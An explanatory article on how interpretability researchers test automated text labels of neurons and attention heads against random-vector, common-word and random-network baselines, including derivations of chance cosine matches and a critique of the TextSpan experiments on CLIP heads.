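# Random-vector and common-word baselines for text labels of neurons and attention heads

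## How a neuron or attention head is given a label in words

A text label is a word, a list of words or a sentence that describes what one part of a neural network responds to or produces. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, attach such labels to neurons, attention heads and other internal parts. Programs now write most of these labels. They return words for almost any part, including parts that represent nothing in particular, so a sensible-looking label is weak evidence by itself. To find out how weak, researchers run the same program on random vectors, on lists of frequent words or on networks with random weights, and see how good the labels can be by chance alone.

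### Neurons, heads and vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) that the model learned in training. The model's layers then update these vectors in turn. An activation is any number or vector that the model computes while processing a particular input. Activations change with the input, unlike the weights, which are numbers fixed by training.

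Most current language models and many image models are transformers, whose layers alternate between an attention step and a feed-forward step. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the feed-forward step's intermediate dimensions. To compute a neuron's activation, which is a single number, the network multiplies the incoming vector by the neuron's weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The neuron has fired if its activation is positive. The layer then multiplies the neuron's outgoing vector by the activation and adds the result to the running representation of the token.

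An attention head moves information between positions in the input. Its output is a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, so it is a vector, while a neuron's output is a single number. The framework in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) covers only units whose activation is a single number, so it excludes heads. Besides neurons, it covers directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units at a time. Here, "component" means any of these units or an attention head.

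A component may have no short description. Feldhus and Kopf note that a single neuron often fires for seemingly unrelated inputs, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

A component can be compared with a word only if both are vectors in the same space. The usual measure is the dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, so it is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and 1 for identical ones.

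### Three ways to get a label

One way to label a neuron or attention head is to pick texts from a fixed candidate pool, using a model that places images and texts in a shared space. The standard model of this kind is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector of the same length. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones, which number more than a billion at the paper's batch size of 32,768.

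Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this space to label CLIP's attention heads. CLIP's image vector is a sum of contributions from the model's parts, so each head's contribution also lies in the shared space, and its dot product with a sentence's embedding measures how well the two agree. Their algorithm, TextSpan, takes a head's outputs over many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, mostly image descriptions. It returns a short list of sentences, selected by how much of the variation in the head's output they account for. For one head, the list began "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Minimalist white backdrop", and the researchers labeled the head "Colors".

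The same method can label neurons in networks other than CLIP, using CLIP as an intermediary. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) run a set of images through both CLIP and the network under study. For each candidate word, they list CLIP's scores for how well the word matches each image. For each neuron, they list its activation on each image. They then label the neuron with the word whose list best fits the neuron's. By default, the candidates are the 20,000 most common English words.

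Vocabulary projection needs no images and no second model. A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with each token's output embedding; the higher the score, the likelier the token. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the same operation to the outgoing vector v of a single neuron. If E is the matrix of output embeddings, Ev gives one score per token, or 50,257 scores for GPT-2. Graduate students then read the 30 highest-scoring tokens and wrote down any pattern that at least four of them shared. One vector's top tokens included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". For attention heads, Feldhus and Kopf describe a related method called MAPS, which projects a head's weight matrices into the vocabulary to produce a table of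 which token the head maps to which.

The third way is to have a language model write the label. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 receives text excerpts on which a neuron fires strongly, with the activations marked, and writes a short description. A model then uses only that description to predict where the neuron will fire on new text. The auto-interpretability score is the agreement between the predicted and real activations.

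Later work varies the language model's input. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) replaces the excerpts with tokens from a vocabulary projection, which combines the second method with the third. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) applies the procedure to attention heads by splitting each head's weight matrices into their most important directions and labelling each direction as if it were a neuron. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert an SAE latent's direction into a language model that they have fine-tuned to write out the latent's meaning, without giving it any excerpts or tokens as evidence.

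### Why a label nearly always comes back

CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron with whichever of 20,000 candidate words scores highest, so every neuron gets a label, even when the best word fits poorly. Oikarinen and Weng observe that not every neuron corresponds to a clear concept, and when they checked 500 random neurons, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of them. Network Dissection, an older method they describe, could leave a neuron unlabeled, because it assigned a concept only where the overlap between the neuron's active image regions and the concept's regions exceeded 0.04. But such a cut-off only helps if one knows what overlap an arbitrary neuron would reach.

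Vocabulary projection has the same property, since every vector puts the vocabulary in some order. The words at the top of that order can look meaningful even when the vector is random. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has eight words with three-number embeddings, and that related words have similar embeddings, as they do in real models. We draw three numbers at random, say g = (0.6, −1.1, 0.4), and project this vector onto the vocabulary.

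| Word | Embedding | Dot product with g |
|---|---|---|
| anchor | (0.5, −0.8, 0.2) | 1.26 |
| harbour | (0.7, −0.6, 0.3) | 1.20 |
| sailor | (0.3, −0.7, 0.6) | 1.19 |
| lemon | (0.9, 0.1, −0.4) | 0.27 |
| tax | (−0.6, 0.2, 0.7) | −0.30 |
| invoice | (−0.7, 0.3, 0.6) | −0.51 |
| choir | (0.1, 0.8, 0.5) | −0.62 |
| violin | (0.2, 0.9, 0.3) | −0.75 |

The vector g is random, but anyone who saw its list, "anchor, harbour, sailor", for a neuron would call it a seafaring neuron. Reversing g's sign gives "violin, choir, invoice", which a tolerant reader would label as music despite "invoice". These themes appear because a random vector that happens to lie near one word also lies near that word's neighbours. Using three dimensions exaggerates how close the match gets. Chance matches are much weaker in the hundreds of dimensions of a real model, but there are also tens of thousands of words to choose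 from.

A language model writing a label does not take the arg max over a pool of candidates, but it is instructed to find a pattern. In *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing groups of neurons, the model is asked to describe the features of text that make the neuron fire, which assumes that such features exist. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), it is asked for a one-sentence summary, and the prompt mentions two sorts of neuron, both of which have a pattern: those that fire on specific words and those that fire throughout a sentence containing some concept. A fluent model will nearly always produce a sentence that fits such a request, and the excerpts are likely to have something in common that it can mention, because they are the most extreme from a large corpus.

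OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a description for each of 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more. GPT-4 is now an old model, and OpenAI found that more capable models wrote higher-scoring labels. However, *SAEExplainer* (2026) still describes hallucinated and over-general explanations as widespread.

Models that write descriptions directly from a vector have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions usually get the theme right but can include false details. For example, if the text is about a dynasty, the description might name a king the text never mentions. *Do Activation Verbalization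 Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gives evidence that models that write such descriptions may need training on the same kind of data as the model they inspect, which fits the suspicion that they draw on their own knowledge and not on the activation.

### Spurious matches

A spurious match is a label that scores well or looks sensible although the component does not represent what the label names. The seafaring label for g is a spurious match that arose by chance alone. Others come from the way people check labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires only on the dogs and the cat. If raters judge labels on those three images alone, "animal" gets a perfect score, the same as "pet". They can tell that "animal" is too broad only if they also see the three images on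 which the neuron doesn't fire. Over all six images, the overlap between firing and label (images with both, divided by images with either) is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two senses in which a neuron can represent a concept. In the observational sense, the neuron fires on all the inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. In the causal sense, the neuron carries the concept's influence on what the model does next. In tests of both, even the highest-confidence labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 neurons had high error rates and little causal effect.

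### Null baselines: random candidates and random components

A score alone can't show whether a match is spurious, because nobody knows in advance what score to expect from noise. A null baseline measures that score by running the same labelling method on material in which the claimed meaning is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the best-known example outside AI. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found with the standard analysis of the day that parts of its brain appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for their number, so some passed by chance. Searching thousands of candidate words for a label carries the same risk.

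A baseline for text labels can randomize either of two things. Using random candidates means keeping the component as it is and replacing the texts, either with random vectors or with words chosen without regard to the task. This tests whether the original texts describe the component better than arbitrary directions or words do. Gandelsman and colleagues built two such pools for their heads, one of common English words and one of vectors with independent normally distributed entries. Each had 3,498 members, as did their pool of sentences. The equal size matters because the best of 3,498 noisy scores will usually beat the best of 100.

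A random-component baseline keeps the texts but replaces the neuron, the head or the whole network with a random one. It tests whether the method would still find a label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and had another model label the latents. In many settings, the auto-interpretability scores were close to those for trained models.

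A label can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Suppose a real neuron's outgoing vector v had yielded "anchor, harbour, sailor". The random-candidates check replaces the eight word embeddings with eight random vectors of the same length and tests whether any of them matches v as closely as "anchor" did. If none does, the label passes. The random-components check keeps the eight words, replaces v with each of a thousand random vectors in turn, and counts how many also yield three related words. If most do, the coherence of the list is no evidence about v, however well "anchor" fits it, because the coherence comes from how the embeddings cluster.

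A label can be accurate even if it scores no better than labels for random components. Heap and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised network still performs basic computation, such as preserving structure already present in its input. Many of the latents they found in random networks fire on one particular token. A label that names the token is then accurate, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything in training. The right baseline therefore depends on the claim being tested. Random weights are suitable for testing the claim that a network has learned a concept. Testing the simpler claim that a latent responds to a certain word requires a control that removes the word's identity. Heap and colleagues do this by giving every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that no word has a stable vector for a latent to respond to, and the scores drop to near chance.

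## How good a match chance alone produces

A calculation can replace the experiment for the simplest null baseline, in which every candidate is an isotropic Gaussian vector. The entries of such a vector are drawn independently from one normal distribution with mean 0, so every direction is equally likely. How well the best candidate matches a component then depends only on the number of dimensions d and the number of candidates M.

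### One random vector

The cosine between a component's direction a and a random direction u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. We can scale both vectors to length 1 without changing their cosine. Since every direction of u is equally likely, we can also rotate the axes until a lies along the first one, and the cosine is then u₁, the first entry of u. Each value of u₁ is as likely as its negative, so the mean is 0. The squares u₁² + … + u_d² add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, which makes the standard deviation 1/√d. This is 0.036 for d = 768, the size of the vectors in both GPT-2 and the CLIP model that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled. The result holds for any a, including the direction of a real attention head.

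In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) show that the density of the cosine ρ between two random d-dimensional vectors is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, as *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) also notes. In hundreds of dimensions the distribution is very close to normal.

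*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this distribution as a baseline for comparing embeddings. It counts a cosine as significant beyond three standard deviations, since over 99.7% of random pairs fall within that range. This rule is reasonable for a single pair chosen in advance, but it fails for the best match among many candidates because some will pass the threshold by chance. In 768 dimensions, three standard deviations is 0.108, and about five of 3,498 random candidates will exceed it.

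### The best of many

The growth with M also has a short derivation. The probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least t with a fixed one is at most exp(−dt²/2), a bound that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, apply to SAEs. The probability that any of M candidates gets that close is at most M times as large. Setting M·exp(−dt²/2) equal to 1 gives

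t = √(2 ln M / d),

and beyond this value the bound drops quickly towards zero.

For realistic pools this estimate is somewhat too high, because the bound overstates the tail. The probability that a normal variable exceeds z standard deviations is closer to exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Setting M times this expression equal to 1 and solving approximately gives the finite-M correction:

z ≈ √(2 ln M) − (ln ln M + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln M)).

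For M = 3,498 that is 4.04 − 0.57 = 3.47 standard deviations, or a cosine of 0.125 in 768 dimensions. The best score varies between random pools, and its median is slightly higher, at about 0.13. The table gives values calculated from the exact density.

| Dimensions d | Candidates M | Standard deviation | √(2 ln M / d) | Median best cosine | Best cosine that 1 pool in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
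| 768 | 3,498 | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 768 | 50,257 | 0.036 | 0.168 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.021 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 3,498 | 0.125 | 0.505 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Pool size matters much less than dimension. Going from 3,498 candidates to GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens raises the typical best cosine only from 0.13 to 0.15, while reducing the dimension from 768 to 64 more than triples it. Accepting matches of either sign effectively doubles the pool size, which adds less than 0.01 to the typical best cosine in 768 dimensions.

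The bound also gives the number of candidates needed to expect a given match by chance. For a cosine of 0.5 in 768 dimensions, that number is at least e⁹⁶, or more than 10⁴¹. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the same geometry to explain how a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Korznikov and colleagues apply the bound to the sizes in the table's third row and get a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given concept's direction.

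The square-root formula fails in very few dimensions. For the eight words in three dimensions that matched a random vector with "anchor, harbour, sailor", it gives 1.18, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. Cai and colleagues derive a limit that stays below 1 for the closest pair among n random vectors, which form about n²/2 pairs. Replacing n²/2 with M in their result gives, to leading order, √(1 − M^(−2/d)), or 0.87 for the eight words. The exact average for eight random directions is 0.78. In their own example, 50 vectors in 30 dimensions can produce a correlation as large as 0.615 by chance.

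The calculation so far assumes the texts are random. If the component is random and the texts are real, the bound M·exp(−dt²/2) still holds, because adding up probabilities doesn't require the candidates to be independent. But a pool with forty sentences about beaches behaves like a smaller pool, so the typical best match will be lower than the values in the table.

### How much a set of random directions covers

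Some methods return a list of labels that are evaluated together. TextSpan, for instance, selects up to 60 texts per CLIP head and measures how well the head's output is preserved when it is projected onto the space those texts span. Random directions also span a space, and the share of the variance that space captures is easy to derive.

If m random directions span a subspace of a d-dimensional space, the captured share of a vector of length 1 is the squared length of its projection onto that subspace. The shares of d perpendicular axes add up to m, the dimension of the subspace. Since the subspace is equally likely to lie in any orientation, each axis has the same average share, m/d. Sixty random directions in 768 dimensions therefore capture 7.8% of the variance on average. For a single vector, the share has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

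This average holds for data of any shape, as long as the directions are not adjusted or selected using the data. If the data lie in a subspace of r dimensions, projecting each candidate onto that subspace first raises the share to m/r, because the m directions then have only r dimensions to cover instead of d. Without that projection, the share stays the same. TextSpan does project its candidates. One head of the CLIP model can span at most 64 dimensions, and with r = 64, 60 random vectors capture 94% of the variance before any selection.

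Greedy selection can raise the share further. In each round, TextSpan picks the candidate along which the head's outputs vary most, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining candidates, and repeats. This doesn't help on perfectly isotropic data, because the variance is the same in every direction. But suppose the outputs have 64 dimensions, with half of the variance along one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 63. A random direction captures 1/64 of the variance on average (1.6%). The best of 3,498 random directions has a cosine of about 0.43 with the dominant direction and captures about 10%. A high share of explained variance can therefore come from the size of the head's output space and the search through the pool, regardless of what the texts mean.

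### Why real embeddings are not isotropic

Real embeddings usually share a mean direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares the average cosine between transformer representations, for several kinds of data, with the 95th percentile for isotropic normal vectors of the same dimension. It finds that isotropic vectors would be very unlikely to reach the averages seen in transformers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.42 between two GPT-2 activations, even after subtracting an SAE's learned bias vector from each.

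An isotropic baseline can be almost useless if the vectors share a mean. Suppose that each vector is a common mean μ plus independent noise of total variance T. The average cosine between two such vectors is then approximately ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + T), which is 0.5 if the two terms are equal. A component that shares this mean would have a cosine of about 0.5 with nearly every word, while the best of 3,498 isotropic vectors would reach 0.13, so nearly any word would beat the baseline. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical model in which two arbitrary words have an average cosine of 0.99. Two uses of the same word could then look highly similar and still be less alike than two random words. The paper therefore uses the average cosine between randomly sampled words as its baseline.

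Subtracting the mean doesn't make the vectors isotropic. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that it brings the average cosine down to about zero however unevenly the remaining variance is spread. The variance can be very uneven, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small subset of "rogue dimensions" dominates the cosine between any two tokens. When variance is uneven, according to *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), cosines overstate how similar the vectors' meanings are and hide differences along low-variance directions.

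As a remedy, that paper proposes whitening, a linear transformation that gives every direction the same variance and removes the correlations. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) measured the cosines of 10,000 random pairs of whitened 300-dimensional word embeddings and found a variance of 1/310, close to the 1/300 that the isotropic formula predicts. According to the same paper, the cosines of centred embeddings without whitening should have a larger variance, and the inverse of that variance could be read as an effective dimension.

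That effective dimension has a simple approximate form. If the variances along perpendicular axes are λ₁, …, λ_d, the dot product of two independent centred vectors has variance Σλᵢ², and each squared length averages Σλᵢ. The variance of the cosine is then about Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)², so

d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If, for example, ten axes of a 768-dimensional space have variance 50 and the other 758 have variance 1, the effective dimension is 1,258² / 25,758, or about 61. For a component drawn from the same distribution, the best of 3,498 chance matches is then around 0.4, about three times the isotropic figure of 0.13. The best chance match would be about 0.6 for a component along one of the ten strong axes, but only about 0.1 for a component along a weak one. The isotropic baseline is therefore far too low for the first component and slightly too high for the second.

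A word whose embedding points along the shared mean will match any component that does the same. In vocabulary projection, the length of the embedding also matters. The dot product of an embedding e with a vector of independent standard normal entries has standard deviation ‖e‖, so the tokens with the longest embeddings tend to rank near both ends of a random vector's list. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), a paper on searching large collections of vectors, models the cosines between one fixed query and a whole collection as approximately normal, with a mean and variance that depend on the data. One can likewise measure the mean and spread of a component's cosines over a broad pool of words, instead of assuming 0 and 1/√d.

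### Three ways to draw the random vectors

A matched random vector has the same mean, spread or covariance as the real vectors it replaces. In the recipes below, z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers.

| Draw | Recipe | Structure it keeps | Structure it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Use z itself, rescaled to a typical real length if the scores are dot products | The number of dimensions, and length if rescaled | Shared mean, unequal variances, correlations |
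| Matched mean and standard deviation | Compute the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each coordinate over the real vectors, then set xⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼzⱼ | Shared mean, rogue dimensions, average squared length | Correlations between coordinates |
| Full covariance, N(0, Σ) | Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the real vectors, factor it as Σ = LLᵀ, then set x = Lz; add the mean μ to keep it | Every high-variance direction and all pairwise correlations | Clusters, and any other structure beyond means and covariances |

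Gandelsman and colleagues drew their random pool isotropically. Geva and colleagues used a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of GPT-2's real outgoing vectors. That distribution reproduces a dominant direction only if it lies along a coordinate axis. One spread evenly over all 768 coordinates raises each coordinate's variance by the same small amount, so sampling each coordinate separately does not reproduce it.

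The full-covariance recipe preserves the correlations between coordinates. It multiplies a standard normal vector z by a matrix L chosen so that LLᵀ = Σ, the covariance of the real vectors, which gives Lz the same covariance. For d = 768, Σ has 295,296 distinct entries, so estimating it takes many real vectors. Korznikov and colleagues used 100,000 tokens and rescaled each draw to length 1. One can also avoid factoring Σ by subtracting the mean from each of n real vectors, multiplying each result by its own standard normal number, adding them up and dividing by √(n − 1). Given those n vectors, the result has exactly the covariance Σ estimated from them.

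How random vectors are drawn can change a conclusion. Researchers had noticed that replacing a GPT-2 activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it changes the model's predictions far more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction, and they interpreted this as a pathology of SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with random directions matched to the covariance of real activations, and most of the gap disappeared, though the result varied by layer. They also found a flaw in an earlier matched baseline, which moved from the original activation towards a random one and so partly subtracted the original. They instead used the difference between two matched random vectors, which had almost the same effect as the difference between two real activations, even though they suspect that real activations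 are more clustered than a normal distribution.

Matching the covariance of the activations can make a random baseline harder or easier to beat, so it is worth running both matched and isotropic draws. In one set of SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with the output directions frozen at random values, isotropic directions explained 43% of the variance in the activations and covariance-matched ones explained 57%. With the input directions frozen instead, isotropic directions explained 48% and covariance-matched ones 11%.

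Random vectors drawn with the pool's full covariance can also preserve some of the meaning under test. If the pool contains many sentences about colour, colour will account for much of its variance, and vectors drawn from N(0, Σ) will tend to point in colour-related directions. A head that responds to colour may then match these vectors nearly as well as it matches the sentences. Its labels would fail to beat the baseline, even though it could still be a colour head, because the individual sentences improve the match little beyond what the covariance already provides.

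## Testing labels of CLIP attention heads against common words and random vectors

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the same CLIP heads with three equal-sized pools: their own sentences, the most common English words, and isotropic Gaussian vectors. The sentences preserved more of the heads' output than either of the other pools, as they should if they describe what the heads do. How much this supports the labels depends on how TextSpan chooses its texts and how few dimensions a head writes into.

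The main experiments used ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP with 24 layers of 16 heads each. The researchers labelled only the 64 heads in the last four layers, because the rest of the network adds little directly to the final image vector. They showed this with mean-ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average over many images, so the output no longer depends on the image. Mean-ablating every feed-forward layer at once lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 image classes, from 75.25% to 74.12%. Mean-ablating all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference.

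### How TextSpan picks its texts

TextSpan starts from two matrices, C and R. Each row of C is the head's contribution to the vector of one image. Each row of R is the CLIP embedding of one candidate text, projected onto the space that the rows of C span. This projection removes any part of the embedding that the head could never produce. The algorithm then repeats four steps until it has m texts.

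1. Compute the dot product of every text with every head output, D = RCᵀ.
2. Choose the text whose dot products vary most from image to image, and call its vector r.
3. Subtract from each head output c its component along r, which is (c·r / ‖r‖²) r, and store what was subtracted.
4. Subtract the component along r from every candidate text as well.

The result is a list of m texts and, for each image, the sum of the stored components. That sum is the projection of the head's output onto the m chosen directions.

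To see the effect of the fourth step, suppose a head's outputs for four images are the two-dimensional vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the pool has three words.

| Text | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Vector after removing "red" | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (0.9, 0.3) | 3.33 | none left | none |
| crimson | (0.8, 0.1) | 2.57 | (0.05, −0.15) | 0.03 |
| round | (0.3, 0.8) | 1.00 | (−0.21, 0.63) | 0.57 |

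TextSpan picks "red" in the first step. "Crimson" comes second, but almost all of it lies along "red", so little of it is left for the next step, and TextSpan picks "round". The second label belongs to the direction (−0.21, 0.63), which is "round" minus its overlap with "red". By the fiftieth step, the direction may have little in common with the sentence used to label it, which is one reason to trust the top of a TextSpan list more than the bottom.

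The two words together capture all the variance in the example, but any two words whose vectors point in different directions would too, even "red" and "crimson", because the outputs have only two dimensions.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, point out that TextSpan is a slightly modified version of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method that approximates a whole set of signals with a few entries from a fixed dictionary. The method selects entries that give a close approximation and does not favour entries that share a theme, so if a head's top five sentences do share one, the algorithm did not force them to.

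### The four pools

Gandelsman and colleagues built the sentence pool by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general image characteristics, one at a time, and giving examples such as "Warm indoor scene". After looking at the first results, they asked for more sentences of the kinds they had found, such as ones about colours and letters, which brought the pool to 3,498 sentences.

The first baseline pool contains the most frequent words in Google's Trillion Word Corpus. The second contains random vectors with standard normal entries. These vectors are much longer than unit vectors, but their overall scale doesn't matter because TextSpan only compares candidates within a pool and divides by length when it projects.

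For a fourth pool, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class that apply to almost all images of the class and don't mention its name. After removing duplicates, they had 28,767 sentences, about eight times as many as in the general pool.

### The accuracy test

For each pool, the researchers replaced the output of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto the texts chosen for that head. They mean-ablated the rest of the network and measured how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet images using the resulting image vectors. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the embeddings of phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua", one per class, and choosing the class with the most similar embedding. They repeated the test with m = 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 texts per head.

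With no texts, every image would have the same vector and accuracy would be 0.1%. With 60 sentences per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. The sentence pool gave higher accuracy than the common words and the random vectors at every m. The paper plots both baselines as curves and gives no numbers for them in the text.

Much of the remaining loss has little to do with the sentences, since mean-ablating the feed-forward layers causes a loss of 1.13 points by itself. If the losses are additive, the earlier attention layers and everything the 60 sentences miss account for only the other 1.35 points.

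### Sixty directions out of about sixty-four

Reducing a head's 768-dimensional output to 60 text directions is only a mild compression, because the outputs lie in a space of about 64 dimensions. A ViT-L head reduces each incoming vector from 1,024 numbers to 64, averages the results over the positions in the image, and expands the average back to 1,024 numbers. The final step, which converts the result to CLIP's 768-dimensional shared space, is linear and so cannot add dimensions. The way the paper divides up layer normalisation, a rescaling step, could add one or two. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) also gives 64 as the rank of these heads' weight matrices.

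Because TextSpan projects its candidates into this space, 60 random vectors capture 94% of the variance on average, while ten capture 16%. The first m principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variance each one holds, capture the most variance that any m directions can. The difference between that maximum and what m random vectors capture is the most by which a pool of candidates could outperform random vectors.

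That room depends on how unevenly the variance is spread across the components. Basile and colleagues found that in the late layers of vision transformers, a head's first principal component holds around 10% of the variance on average. The table uses 10% for illustration, with each later component holding a tenth less than the one before.

| Texts per head, m | Variance captured by the best possible directions | Variance captured by random directions, without selection |
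|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 16% |
| 20 | 88% | 31% |
| 30 | 96% | 47% |
| 40 | 99% | 63% |
| 50 | over 99% | 78% |
| 60 | over 99% | 94% |

Choosing from 3,498 random vectors instead of taking the first ones drawn would raise the values in the last column, but no pool can exceed the values in the middle column. In this example, pools can differ by tens of percentage points for m between 10 and 30, but by only about 6 points at m = 60. The real spectrum surely looks different, and a small share of the variance could matter a lot for distinguishing two classes. Still, any pool with enough independent directions should do well at m = 60.

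The experiments are consistent with this in one respect. With few texts per head, the class-specific sentences gave higher accuracy than the general ones, but at m = 60 the two pools gave fairly similar results. The 72.77% figure by itself is therefore hardly any evidence for the sentences. The lead over random vectors at m = 10 or 20 is better evidence, because with so few directions, a poorly chosen set loses most of the head's output.

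### Other reasons the sentences could win

The accuracy test favours text embeddings that resemble the class names, whether or not they describe the head. Suppose t is the embedding of a class name, c is a head's output, and Pc is the projection of c onto the chosen texts. The head originally contributed c·t to the score of that class. After the replacement it contributes Pc·t, so the error is

c·t − Pc·t = c·(t − Pt).

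The error vanishes if t lies in the span of the chosen texts. "An image with dogs" and "An image of a Chihuahua" come from the same encoder and have almost the same form, so their embeddings are probably close, while a random vector has no such similarity to the class text. The sentences could therefore preserve accuracy by covering the directions in which the class names differ, even if they described the head's responses poorly. The class-specific pool's success fits this explanation, because ChatGPT wrote its sentences from the class names. The pool could also have succeeded because a larger pool contains closer matches, and the study did not include a random pool of 28,767 vectors, which could distinguish the two explanations.

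Common words are a better control than random vectors because, like the sentences, they come from CLIP's text encoder. If any text worked equally well, they should have matched the sentences, but they did worse. However, the words differ from the sentences in form as well as meaning. CLIP learned from captions, and a single word is an unusual caption. Many of the most frequent words, such as "the" and "of", also don't describe anything visible. Putting each common word into a phrase like "An image of a …" would have kept the form of a caption while still selecting words by frequency. Without that control, one can't tell how much of the sentences' advantage comes from their meaning.

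The random pool has a similar weakness. Its vectors are isotropic, while Gentile and colleagues note that CLIP's text embeddings cluster in a cone-shaped region. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the sentence embeddings would have been a harder baseline, and might have shown that part of the sentences' lead over isotropic vectors comes from the general shape of CLIP's text space.

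In a second round of prompting, Gandelsman and colleagues added colours and letters to the sentence pool because the first results had featured them, but they did not adjust the baselines in the same way. One head's top five sentences describe photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X. The list is this uniform only because the pool contained so many letters. This doesn't make the label wrong, since a pool without letters could not have described such a head at all. But some of the sentences' advantage over the baselines may come from fitting the pool to these particular heads. Freezing the pool and then testing it on a different model would have avoided this problem.

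### Coverage does not make a label true

Even if a lead for the pool survived all these objections, it would apply only to the pool as a whole, averaged over 64 heads. Some of those heads have coherent lists and others don't. For example, the list for the first head in layer 20 begins "Picture taken in Hungary", "Image taken in New England", "Futuristic technological concept", "Playful siblings". The accuracy test scores this list the same way as the five letters, because both provide directions along which the head's outputs vary. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no clear role. They suggest that such heads may not correspond to a coherent property, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that several heads may have a role only in combination.

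The sentences are also less specific to individual heads than one head's list suggests. "An image with dogs" is among the top five for at least four heads. At m = 60, the 64 heads are assigned a total of 3,840 sentences from a pool of 3,498, so some sentences must be assigned to more than one head.

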